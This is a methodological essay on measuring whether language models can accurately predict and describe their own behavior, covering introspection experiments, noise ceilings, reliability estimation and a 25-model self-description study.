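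GPT-4o and Llama each predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points. More training data didn't close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. That is higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison, so Llama's advantage may be closer to 13 points than 17.

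In a further experiment, the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself was fine-tuned on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behavior. It got no new training in self-prediction. On questions where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. The test questions were then rebalanced to give the old and new behavior the same baseline, in case the new behavior was easier to guess because it was more uniform. The figures barely changed (36.3% and 21.3%).

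The ability was narrow. Models were poor at predicting properties of their longer responses, such as the name of a story's main character. Training in self-prediction also didn't significantly help GPT-4o predict whether it would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", a task close to the pushback test. With or without training, its accuracy on this and two similar tasks was between 47% and 55%.

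### Does randomness limit these scores?

Noise probably has very little effect on the main results. At temperature 0 the response is nearly fixed, so m is close to 1 and a perfect self-report should score close to 100%. Models running on a company's servers can occasionally give different answers at this setting, and Binder and colleagues did not report a noise ceiling. But randomness alone would limit a perfect self-report to 49% only if the most likely answer occurred about half the time on average, which is very implausible at temperature 0. GPT-4o also reached 92% when predicting which multiple-choice options it would pick, so its behavior on those questions must have been quite stable. Most of its errors on other questions were real prediction errors.

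Randomness also cannot explain the advantage of self-prediction, because both models had to predict the same recorded responses. For yes-or-no questions with the same m, noise multiplies the difference in accuracy between two predictors by 2m − 1. If m were 0.8, a true advantage of 20 points would be measured as 12. Any noise in the data therefore probably made the advantage look smaller than it was.

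Sampling at temperature 0 changes what the model has to predict. Suppose a model is asked to name an animal, each name is one token, and the model has a 40% chance of saying "cat", 30% of "bear" and 30% of "deer". At temperature 0 it says "cat", so the correct prediction for the second letter is "a". At temperature 1, where the model samples in proportion to these probabilities, the second letter is "e" 60% of the time. A model that correctly reports what it would usually do in ordinary use would answer "e" and fail this item. The test also scores a 51% preference the same way as a 99% preference, so some wrong predictions are about near ties.

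Binder and colleagues measured full distributions in a separate test of calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. They sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 prompts at temperature 1. They then sorted the possible answers into bins by how often the model gave them, compared actual and predicted frequencies in each bin, and averaged the absolute differences. For the second letter of an animal's name, Llama's average error was 8.7 percentage points after training on its own behavior and 23.0 points without training. The error was 21.3 points when another model made the predictions.

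Noise does limit this score. A rate based on 20 samples is typically off by 10 points when the true rate is 70%. Averaging over many prompts removes most of that error, but sorting by the measured rate brings some of it back, because answers land in the highest bin partly by luck. If the measured rates have a reliability of 0.9, answers that seem 40 points more common than average are really about 36 points more common, so even a perfect prediction would look 4 points too low in that bin. Some of Llama's 8.7-point error may therefore be noise, but the same noise affects the other model's score, so it can't account for most of the difference between 8.7 and 21.3. On questions about wealth-seeking and similar choices, however, Llama's predictions about itself were less well calibrated than the other model's (25.3 against 19.5 points).

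### The dispute over privileged access

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) later disputed how to interpret this advantage, objecting that a model might predict itself better than a second model does merely because the second model is different. Similar models should predict each other fairly well, and every model is most similar to itself. A fair test has to check whether a model's advantage in predicting itself is larger than expected given how similar the two models are.

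Song and colleagues ran this test on 21 open models without fine-tuning. They asked each model, for instance, which of two sentences was better English, and compared its answers with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The correlation between answers and probabilities was never above 0.25 in the grammar experiment, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of similar models. Sampling noise can't explain this, because Song and colleagues read the probabilities directly instead of estimating them from responses.

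However, their result doesn't contradict *Looking Inward*, where the untrained models also barely beat the baseline. The similarity objection is also weaker when the second model has learned from thousands of examples of the first model's behavior, though this training may not remove every difference between them.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, proposed a stricter definition of introspection, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could using the same amount of computation or less. They had four models write a sentence and judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models did.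 Temperature is hard for a model to detect in itself because the software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities. Song and colleagues accepted that *Looking Inward* had found evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models.

Evidence from models without special training is mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021). One of its four tasks compared predictions about ethical dilemmas with the model's average choice over only 10 runs, so noise may have hidden part of the advantage on that task. Blandfort and Pawar found that the correlation between a model's self-reports and its own behavior was only 0.02 higher than the correlation with other models' behavior. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged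 access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

Part of the dispute is about what a model does when it predicts itself correctly. Binder and colleagues suspected that it simulates its own response internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would count as privileged access, but not as introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. The distinction matters for claims about self-awareness but much less to a developer who wants to know how a model will behave, since a correct simulation gives the right answer whether or not it counts as introspection.

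## Which variation in behavior counts as noise, and how is reliability estimated?

The ceilings and corrections so far account only for noise from sampling a few conversations. A second test of the same model might also use new questions, a differently phrased objection or another grader, or the company might have updated the model in between. A researcher has to decide which of these differences to count as noise, and that decision alone can change the reliability of the same data set from nearly 1 to below one half.

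### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of noise is the random sampling of responses. Setting the temperature to 0 removes only part of the noise. Served models can still vary a little, because the hardware may add numbers in a different order when the load changes, and a tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Many tests also contain other random parts. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent and a second language model plays the customer. Setting the agent's temperature to 0 would not stop the customer's messages from varying.

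Temperature 0 also changes what the experimenters measure, as in the animal-naming example. When a single token decides the outcome, a model with a 55% chance of giving way will give way every time at temperature 0. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls lowering the temperature brittle because it works only for exactly the same model, and also notes that it changes the average score. Averaging over repeated answers does not change the expected score.

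Even when a model's answers never vary, its score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Another 100 equally good questions could easily reverse the order, since the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 from one set to the next. Wang calls this variation *data noise*, and uses *prediction noise* for the variation between repeated answers to the same question.

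Wording and format can matter more than either. Lin's review describes an experiment in which relabeling the options of moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a model's preferences. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same safety questions and found differences of about 5 to 20 percentage points. On sycophancy questions, models looked 19.6 points safer in the open-ended version. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones.

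Random disagreement between graders averages out over many conversations, but consistent bias does not. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), on product release decisions, similarly distinguishes between the noise from testing on a limited set of tasks, which shrinks as the set grows, and the bias of a language model acting as judge. The choice of scoring rule can also determine the conclusion. Gringras calculated that a keyword-based refusal detector would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

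Grader bias can lower reliability even when it is the same in every subject. Suppose the grader for the pushback test misses 10% of cases where the model gives way and wrongly flags 10% of cases where it holds firm. A true rate of 30% would then be measured as 34% on average, and every difference between subjects would shrink by a fifth. With 10 conversations per subject and a spread of 15 points in the true rates, reliability would drop from 0.55 to 0.41. If the grader is stricter about law than about chemistry, the difference in grading will look like a real difference in behavior.

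Finally, the model may change. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists unannounced provider updates among the reasons a study may not replicate, and asks researchers to record the version and date of every query. Blandfort and Pawar collected their data between June and August 2026 and treat their saved measurements as the reference because served models change over time. If experimenters test law in June and chemistry in August, an update in July will look like a difference between the subjects. Randomizing the order of the tests prevents this, and running the same conversations at the start and end shows whether anything changed.

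### The claim decides what is noise

Suppose the experimenters show the model 20 law questions and it reports that it would give way on six of them. This claim is about those 20 questions. If the model happens to be easily swayed on them, an accurate report should reflect that, so the differences between questions are signal. The only noise is random variation in the sampled responses.

Suppose instead that the model says "I am cautious in general". The 20 questions are then a small sample of the situations the claim covers, so their peculiarities are noise. Another 20 would have given a different rate. Wang makes the same point about tests of ability. Someone who cares only about a fixed set of questions, as in a driving test with published questions, needs to measure only prediction noise, but most people want to know about the ability behind the answers.

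| Self-report | What counts as noise | What a repeat of the test should change |
|---|---|---|
| "I would give way on 6 of these 20 questions" | Sampling of responses | Nothing except the random draw |
| "I give way in 30% of law conversations" | Sampling of responses, choice of questions | The questions |
| "I give way in 30% of law conversations, however the user objects" | Sampling of responses, choice of questions, wording of the objection | The questions and the wording |

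Blandfort and Pawar asked for two kinds of self-report. In some conditions, the model had only a description of the situation, and in others it saw the exact test questions. They compared both kinds of report with the same measured rates of behavior. Those rates are less reliable as evidence about a type of situation than about the exact questions, so the ceiling on measured accuracy is lower for reports based only on a description.

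Grader errors are noise for nearly any self-report, since the model is describing what it would do, not what a grader would conclude. With some scores, the two are hard to separate. Blandfort and Pawar point out that to predict its accuracy on exam questions, a model has to know both how it would answer and which answers the key marks as correct. An error in the key would lower the measured accuracy of the self-report even if the model predicted its own answers perfectly.

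If a company updates a model between June and August, the June version's self-report is still about the June version, so behavior measured in August is evidence about a different model. The change in behavior would count as noise only if the claim were about whatever model the company serves under that name.

Which variation matters also depends on the score. A correlation ignores overall level, so a change of wording lowers it only if it affects some conditions more than others. Gringras found this kind of uneven effect across models with map-reduce, a method in which a program splits a task into pieces, passes them to separate model calls and combines the answers. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8.

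### Reliable across samples, unreliable across scenarios

If a subject has only four questions, and the model gives way on them 5%, 10%, 15% and 90% of the time, the average rate is 30%. The outcome of a single conversation about a randomly chosen question then has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Of this, 0.089 is the chance variation within a question, p(1 − p), where p is the question's rate, averaged over the four questions. The other 0.121 is the variance of the four rates around their average. A different set of four questions could easily have included none with a rate as high as 90%.

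The same split works for a test with many subjects. Let V be the variance of true rates across subjects, Q the variance across questions within a subject, and U the average chance variance within a question. If the experimenters use q questions per subject and run each one t times, then

variance of measured rates = V + Q/q + U/(q × t)

For a claim about these exact questions, the first two terms are signal. For a claim about the subject, only V is. So

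R for the same questions = (V + Q/q) / variance of measured rates

R for new questions = V / variance of measured rates

In the pushback example, the true rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 15 points across subjects, so V is 0.0225. Suppose rates also have a standard deviation of 30 points across the questions within a subject, so Q is 0.09. That leaves 0.0975 for U. The experimenters can run 100 conversations per subject and divide them in different ways.

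| Questions per subject | Runs per question | R for the same questions | R for new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

With four questions, the measured rates barely change when the experimenters repeat the test, but half of their variance does not reflect the subject as a whole. A perfect report about subjects in general would therefore have an expected correlation of only 0.70 with the measured rates. A researcher who had calculated a ceiling of 0.99 from repeated runs would wrongly attribute the gap to errors in the report. Running each question a million times would raise the reliability for new questions only from 0.49 to 0.50.

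The earlier formula, R = n/(n + k), assumes that each conversation is an independent draw from the subject's pool of questions, as in the bottom row. With four questions, the 100 conversations are only as informative about the subject as eight conversations on eight different questions.

Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when measuring differences between two models on the same questions. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. That variation does not cancel when comparing law with chemistry within one model, because the two subjects have different questions, so Wang's results are not a reason to favor more runs over more questions in that comparison.

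Psychologists call this kind of analysis *generalizability theory*. It estimates how much variance comes from each source, then predicts the reliability of untested designs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a procedure for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses it to determine whether an audit needs more repeated runs, more models or both. A single reliability figure cannot show this.

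The choice of prompt template can add much more noise than the choice of test items. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. With one prompt template and one sample of test items, the reliability for ranking models was 0.018. Adding unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited templates would raise it to 0.541. Probe scores aren't behavior, but a behavioral test that uses a single prompt template could have the same weakness, and adding questions wouldn't reveal it.

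Evidence on behavior itself also suggests that results often fail to carry over. When Blandfort and Pawar measured behavior again on newly generated scenarios, the new rates had an average correlation of only 0.14 with the original ones. Gringras estimated how well a combined score from four safety benchmarks would generalize and got a reliability of 0.25, but with only six models the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.88).

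### Four ways to estimate reliability

The most direct way to estimate reliability is to run the test twice and correlate the two sets of measured rates, as in Spearman's correction. This estimate leaves out error from anything the runs share, such as the questions, the wording and any bias in the grader. Two runs on the same afternoon also cannot show whether the model will be different next month.

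Researchers who have only one run can split it. They divide each subject's conversations at random into two halves, calculate a rate from each half, and correlate the two sets of rates. Because each half has only half as many conversations, this correlation is lower than the reliability of the full test. The adjustment follows from R = n/(n + k). If the halves correlate at 0.50, each half must contain k conversations, so the full test has 2k and its reliability is 2k/3k, or 0.67. For any correlation h between the halves,

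R = 2h / (1 + h)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910.

A single random split can overstate reliability by chance, so it is better to average over many. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, used ratings by 25 people of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They made 20 random splits of the raters into groups of 12 and 13, averaged the correlations between the groups, applied the Spearman–Brown formula and took the square root as the ceiling for computer vision models that predicted the ratings. They also trained each type of vision model ten times, measured how well the predictions agreed across training runs, and used this agreement to calculate a lower ceiling that allows for noise in both the ratings and the predictions.

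Split-half reliability depends more on what the researcher splits than on how often. In the test with four questions per subject, splitting the 25 runs of each question leaves all four questions in both halves and gives a reliability of 0.98. Putting two questions in each half gives a correlation of 0.32 between the halves, which the adjustment raises to a reliability of 0.49. If a study reports a "split-half reliability" without saying what it split, readers can't tell which of these two kinds of reliability it measured.

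*Parallel prompts* extend the idea to wording. The experimenters write several versions of a prompt that mean the same thing, measure every subject with each version, and correlate the results. This includes noise from the wording, but only from the versions they wrote. The versions also have to test the same disposition. "I'm sure it's B" and "I really think it's B" probably do, but "Are you sure?" puts less pressure on the model, so a low correlation with the other versions might reflect a real difference in behavior.

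The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that lies between subjects rather than within them. For a single conversation, it is V/(V + W), where W is the total variance within a subject (Q + U). In the pushback example, it is 0.11 for a single conversation and 0.55 for the average of 10, so a researcher has to state which one is reported. Contreras, for instance, found only modest agreement between people rating the same item but higher reliability for the average rating of each model.

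Like split halves, an intraclass correlation reflects only the sources of variation that the researcher includes. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) notes that the usual figure for agreement between two graders treats the writing task as fixed. Most people who use the scores want to generalize to other tasks, so they need a coefficient that treats both graders and tasks as samples. In Lin's workflow, researchers report intraclass correlations and the number of clusters (groups of related responses), and avoid analyzing dependent responses as if they were independent. It would be a mistake, for example, to treat 100 conversations on four questions as 100 separate pieces of evidence about a subject.

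Reliability can be low even when the graders did good work, if the models' scores barely differ. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the safety calibration dimension had a reliability of 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on it. All the other dimensions reached at least 0.80.

### Why a stable self-report need not be accurate

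All four methods also work for self-reports, but they show only whether the model gives the same answer again, not whether that answer can be trusted. In Contreras's study, the models' questionnaire scores correlated at 0.965 or higher from one set of runs to another. But the models' order on direct statements was unrelated to their order on short scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07. Both formats asked for self-reports, so this mismatch arose without any comparison with behavior.

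Stable answers can mislead about self-knowledge even when the respondent is honest. In *Limited Self-knowledge and Survey Response Behavior*, the economists Falk, Henkel and colleagues (2025) assume that survey respondents combine a noisy impression of their own trait with what they know about the average person. The less precise the impression, the more weight they put on the average. Under this model, answers are stable both for people who know themselves very well, because their impressions are precise, and for people who hardly know themselves, because they always answer close to the average.

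Suppose the true rates in the pushback test average 30% and spread by 15 points. If the error variance of one model's impressions is ten times the variance of the true rates, and the error variance of another's is a tenth of it, both models' repeated answers about one subject will vary by about 4.3 points. But the first model's average answers for different subjects will spread by only 1.4 points, compared with 13.6 for the second, and its single answers will correlate with the true rates at 0.30, compared with 0.95.

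Falk and colleagues estimate self-knowledge by dividing the variance between items by the variance of repeated answers to the same item. They tested this on people who estimated the number of dots in 60 images, shown for 7.5 seconds to some participants and half a second to others. The ratio was higher in the group that saw the images for longer, and people with higher ratios gave answers that better predicted the true numbers.

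Using this ratio on language models would be risky. The method assumes that a respondent's impressions center on the respondent's own trait, but a model's may center on something else, such as what it has read about AI assistants in general. Such a model could give different answers for different subjects, repeat them almost exactly, and get a high ratio while being wrong about itself. A report's reliability sets an upper limit on its accuracy but doesn't guarantee any accuracy. Consistent with this, Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions were reliable on resampling, but their self-reports had almost no correlation with their behavior.

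### The error in simulating repeats

A researcher who has only the measured rates can't split the individual responses to estimate reliability, but can simulate repeated measurements instead. If the model gave way in 3 of 10 law conversations, a program draws two new sets of 10 conversations with a 30% chance of giving way in each conversation. It does the same for every subject and then correlates the two sets of simulated rates.

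This makes the measurement look too reliable. The measured rates already contain noise, and the simulation treats them as true. Let M be the variance of the measured rates, which equals V + W/n when every conversation uses a different question. A real repeat of the test would share only V with the original, but both simulated sets share the whole of M, and each then gets a fresh helping of noise, W/n. So

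simulated R = M / (M + W/n)

Noise makes up a share 1 − R of the measured variance, so W/n equals (1 − R) × M. Substituting this and canceling M gives

simulated R = 1 / (2 − R)

The formula is very slightly off for small n, because estimating rates from a few conversations slightly understates the chance variance.

| True R | Simulated R | True ceiling | Simulated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 |
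| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The error is small for a precise test and large for a noisy one, where the researcher most needs the ceiling. When R is 0.50, a perfect report is expected to correlate with the measured rates at 0.71. Dividing that correlation by the simulated ceiling of 0.82 instead of the true ceiling of 0.71 gives 0.87, so the perfect report seems imperfect. If the model behaves identically in every subject, the simulation still produces a reliability of about 0.50 by chance.

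Blandfort and Pawar estimated their ceilings by simulating 300 pairs of replicates from the measured rates for each combination of model and test. They don't report the size of the replicates, which strongly affects the estimates. With full-size replicates, about half of the tests in which the conditions did not really differ would pass their reliability cut-off of 0.5. Half-size replicates with the Spearman–Brown adjustment have the same bias. Without the adjustment, half-size replicates give an estimate of 1/(3 − 2R), where R is the true reliability. This is correct at 0.5 but too high below that and too low above it.

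An error in the opposite direction can occur when several responses come from the same question, because a simulation based on the overall rate treats differences between questions as chance. For the subject with rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 90%, it would use a variance of 0.21 per conversation, although the chance variance on those questions is only 0.089. Blandfort and Pawar's test of demographic bias pools ten responses to each of several templates, so this error could have affected it. For a claim about new questions, the same simulation would understate the uncertainty, because it would treat repeated runs of one question as if each had used a new one.

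The simplest remedy is to subtract the sampling variance, as in Schumacker's method. Suppose the model is tested in five subjects, with 10 conversations per subject and a different question in each conversation, and gives way in 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6 of the 10. The variance of these rates is 0.050 (dividing by four, one less than the number of subjects). The sampling variance for a subject with measured rate b and n conversations is b(1 − b)/(n − 1), which averages 0.019 here. Subtracting leaves 0.031 for the true differences between subjects, so the reliability R is 0.031/0.050, or 0.62. Simulating repeats from the same five rates would give about 0.75. One reason is that a subject in which the model never gave way in 10 conversations has a rate of exactly zero in every simulated repeat, although a model with a true rate of 5% would never give way in 10 conversations 60% of the time.

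With few subjects, the subtraction sometimes gives a negative variance. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the usual practice of setting negative estimates to zero. This is sensible for a single test, although it makes the reliability zero, so Spearman's correction would divide by zero. A researcher who averages variance estimates over many tests should keep the negative values, as with corrected squared errors.

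The alternative is to fit a *beta-binomial model*, which assumes that the true rates follow a beta distribution and that each count is a random draw given the true rate. Fitting finds the two parameters of the beta distribution that make the observed counts most probable. Their sum is the noise ratio k, so k was 10 for the firmer model, whose distribution was Beta(2, 8). The method works well when subjects have different numbers of conversations. It also allows a sound simulation, which draws new true rates from the fitted distribution and then two sets of conversations from each rate. If the true rates fall into two clusters, say around 10% and 50%, a beta distribution will fit them poorly, and the simple subtraction is safer.

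## Does noisy measurement explain the gap between 25 models' self-descriptions and their behavior?

In Contreras's study of 25 models, the models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behavior. Noise in the ratings can't explain this low average, because Contreras's estimate of their reliability implies that perfectly accurate self-descriptions should still have correlated with them at about 0.65. But the results differ a lot across the study's five traits, and for some traits the measurements are too noisy to support a conclusion.

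### Five traits from 300 items

Most earlier questionnaire studies gave models personality tests written for people. When the scores didn't match behavior, the models might have described themselves badly, or human traits such as extraversion might have been the wrong categories for a language model. Contreras tried to rule out the second explanation by writing 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for or refusing harmless requests. The items comprised 240 statements that a model rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and 60 short scenarios. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

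He then ran a factor analysis on the 240 statements, which groups together statements that models answer in similar ways. He kept 100 statements in five groups and named each group after a trait:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with their situation
- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgment
- Guardedness: refusing ambiguous requests and playing it safe
- Boldness: giving original, confident and opinionated answers
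- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

The first 15 runs and the last 15 produced nearly the same groups, and the models' scores barely changed between them. Nearly all the random error in the comparison therefore comes from measuring behavior.

To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 user messages, four for each trait. In one, the user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes, and in another, a novelist wants a realistic scene about getting a fake driver's license. Each of the 25 models answered each message five times, which gave 2,500 responses. He then recruited 151 people to rate 300 of these responses on five statements, one per trait. The statement for guardedness was that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked". They gave 906 ratings, with a median of 37 per model and a minimum of 17, for GPT-5.4.

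### From ratings to ceilings

For individual responses, the intraclass correlations between raters ranged from only 0.18 for responsiveness to 0.43 for guardedness. But the comparison with self-descriptions depends on the reliability of each model's average rating.

Contreras estimated it from 1,000 random splits of each model's ratings into halves, with the Spearman–Brown adjustment. The reliabilities ranged from 0.31 to 0.62.

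For guardedness, the self-descriptions have a reliability of 0.975 and the behavioral measure has a reliability of 0.62, so the ceiling on their correlation is √(0.975 × 0.62), or 0.78. Dividing the observed correlation of −0.14 by this ceiling gives a corrected correlation of −0.18.

| Trait | Observed correlation | 95% interval | Reliability of ratings | Ceiling | Corrected correlation | Corrected interval |
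|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.26 | −0.31 to 0.68 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.18 | −0.98 to 0.42 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.18 | −0.63 to 0.21 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 | −0.47 to 0.67 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.71 | −0.32 to 1.25 |

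The last column, which is not in Contreras's paper, gives the ends of his intervals divided by the ceilings. This treats the reliabilities as known, but they are estimates from 25 models, so proper intervals would be wider.

### What each result rules out

Guardedness gives the clearest result. If self-descriptions had a true correlation of 0.4 with behavior, the expected observed correlation would be 0.31, but Contreras observed −0.14. The upper end of the corrected interval is 0.21, so a moderate positive correlation is unlikely, although the interval includes fairly strong negative ones. Contreras computed his intervals by repeatedly resampling the 25 models. A standard formula for 25 independent models would put the upper end at 0.35 after correction, which is still below 0.4.

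Deference has the same corrected correlation, −0.18, but its interval runs from −0.98 to 0.42, which includes both an almost perfect inverse relation and a moderate positive one. A reader who sees only the two corrected values would miss this difference in uncertainty.

For responsiveness and boldness, the upper ends of the intervals are close to 0.7. Contreras concludes that correcting for noise leaves four of the five correlations near zero. That fairly describes the estimates but overstates the evidence, because models could still be reasonably good at describing their own responsiveness and boldness.

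Contreras treats verbosity as a partial exception. The observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the ceiling of 0.56, which is the correlation a perfect self-description would be expected to have with the ratings. The corrected correlation is therefore 0.71, which would be a good result for any self-report, but its interval of −0.32 to 1.25 is so wide that the size of the relation is almost unknown. With 25 models, even a perfect self-description could easily produce a correlation of 0.40 by chance. Contreras calculated that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.40.

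Word counts provide a check that doesn't depend on raters, and they should contain little noise because each model's average covers 100 responses. Self-described verbosity correlated with word count at only 0.12 (interval −0.23 to 0.47). Oddly, self-described guardedness correlated with it more strongly, at 0.46. Length may be the wrong comparison, since many of the verbosity statements are about disclaimers and offers of help, but self-described verbosity correlated at only 0.26 with the number of disclaimers and 0.35 with the number of offers.

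The average correlation over all five traits is more precise than the correlation for any single trait, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.18. If the true correlations averaged 0.4, the observed average should have been about 0.26, which is above that interval. Noise therefore doesn't explain the overall gap, though it could explain much of the gap for verbosity.

### Some of the noise is missing from the estimate

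The ceilings may be too high, because the reliability estimate leaves out some of the error. Contreras split ratings, rather than responses, into halves, and each rated response had about three ratings. Ratings of the same response often fell in different halves, so anything unusual about that response affected both halves and made them agree more.

The choice of messages causes a similar problem. People rated only 7 to 19 responses per model, and the mix of messages differed between models. For example, none of the rated responses from Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a message written to invite boldness, and the raters scored it as the least bold of the 25 models. That score may reflect the messages more than the model.

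If the claim is about a model's general habits, these differences count as error, and the true reliabilities are lower than the table shows. This would hardly matter for guardedness, because its reliability would have to fall from 0.62 to about 0.16 before the corrected interval included a correlation of 0.4. For the other traits, lower reliability would widen intervals that are already wide.

Comparing the models on one message at a time avoids the problem of uneven mixes. When Contreras did this, the correlation for verbosity was positive on 13 of the 20 messages and averaged 0.22 (p = 0.008). He found no clear relation for any other trait. Each correlation rests on very few ratings per model, so it should be well below the true value. Models' self-descriptions probably carry some information about their verbosity, but how much is unclear.

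He also analyzed each trait using only the four messages written for it. For guardedness, the correlation changed from negative to positive, at 0.35 (interval −0.05 to 0.62), and it was positive on each of the four messages. This subset has a median of only 7 ratings per model, and the result isn't statistically significant after correcting for testing five traits. Still, it limits what can be concluded from the negative result across all 20 messages. Most of those messages, such as a question about the difference between crocodiles and alligators, give a model little reason to be cautious. A model's self-description might not predict how guarded it seems across such a mix but still predict how it responds to a risky request.

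The same analysis produced a correlation of −0.42 for responsiveness, with an interval of −0.66 to −0.12, which excludes zero. But the estimated reliability of those ratings was −0.01. Ratings with no reliability should not correlate with anything, so the result is probably due to chance, and Contreras rightly treats it only as a hypothesis.

### Model judges agree more with the self-descriptions

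Contreras also used three language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate the full set of responses on the same five statements. None rated models from its own developer. Their ratings agreed fairly well with the human ones, with an average correlation of 0.51 across the five traits.

For four traits, the model judges' ratings had no clear relation to the self-descriptions either. But for responsiveness, the correlation was 0.53 (interval 0.32 to 0.72), compared with 0.18 for the human raters. A researcher who relied on model judges alone would have concluded that models describe their responsiveness quite well.

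One possible reason is that the model judges and the models under test have the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, while human raters have a different one. Contreras tested whether simpler features explained the agreement by controlling for response length, formatting and exclamation marks. The correlation between self-descriptions and model judges' ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

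He also ran two statistical tests. The first, Steiger's test, compares two correlations that share a variable. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was significant (p = 0.042), but he notes that it would not remain so after correcting for testing five traits. The test also ignores the difference in noise between the two sets of ratings. The model judges rated 100 responses per model, many more than the human raters did. Suppose the model judges' averages were perfectly reliable and self-descriptions tracked both sets of ratings equally well. Given the correlation of 0.53 with the model judges, the expected correlation with the human raters would then be only 0.36. Noisier human ratings could therefore account for up to half of the difference between 0.53 and 0.18.

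The second test doesn't have this problem. Suppose that a single underlying trait explains all the agreement between self-descriptions, human ratings and model ratings. Each source reflects that trait to some degree, which Contreras expresses as a number between 0 and 1: *a* for self-descriptions, *b* for model judges and *c* for human raters. The correlation between two sources is the product of their numbers. So

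(self–judge correlation) × (human–judge correlation) = ab × bc = ac × b²

Since *b*² is at most 1, this product can't be larger than *ac*, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings. Noise makes *a*, *b* and *c* smaller but doesn't affect the inequality. For responsiveness, the product was 0.32, larger than the observed correlation of 0.18. But the interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to 0.07, so a single shared trait remains possible. Contreras calls the pattern suggestive, which seems right.

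An earlier version of the paper formally rejected the single-trait explanation and reported a positive correlation for guardedness. Both results disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring error. He had not reverse-scored the items that pointed the opposite way from the rest of their trait. Reliability estimates would not have revealed the error, because a wrongly scored questionnaire can produce the same wrong score every time.

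### Other explanations for the gap

Contreras concludes that current models' self-descriptions are largely unrelated to their open-ended behavior. He suggests that post-training teaches models to present themselves as helpful assistants without making them behave that way. Noise can't explain the low average, but several other features of the study could.

His scoring key shows one of them. Agreeing with a statement raises a model's score on the relevant trait for all 45 guardedness, boldness and verbosity statements, and lowers it for all 55 responsiveness and deference statements. A model that agreed with everything would therefore score as extremely guarded, bold and verbose, and as neither responsive nor deferential. Some statements also contradict each other. A model's boldness score rises if it agrees that it states things plainly without qualification, and also if it agrees that it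 reminds users that individual situations differ.

Part of each score may therefore reflect how readily a model agrees with statements in general. This tendency would repeat in every run, so the correction for noise can't remove it. It would make the self-descriptions look reliable while weakening their relation to behavior. Contreras had worded about half of the original 240 statements in reverse to guard against it, but the final scales lost that protection. He acknowledges that the tendency may inflate the scales' internal consistency.

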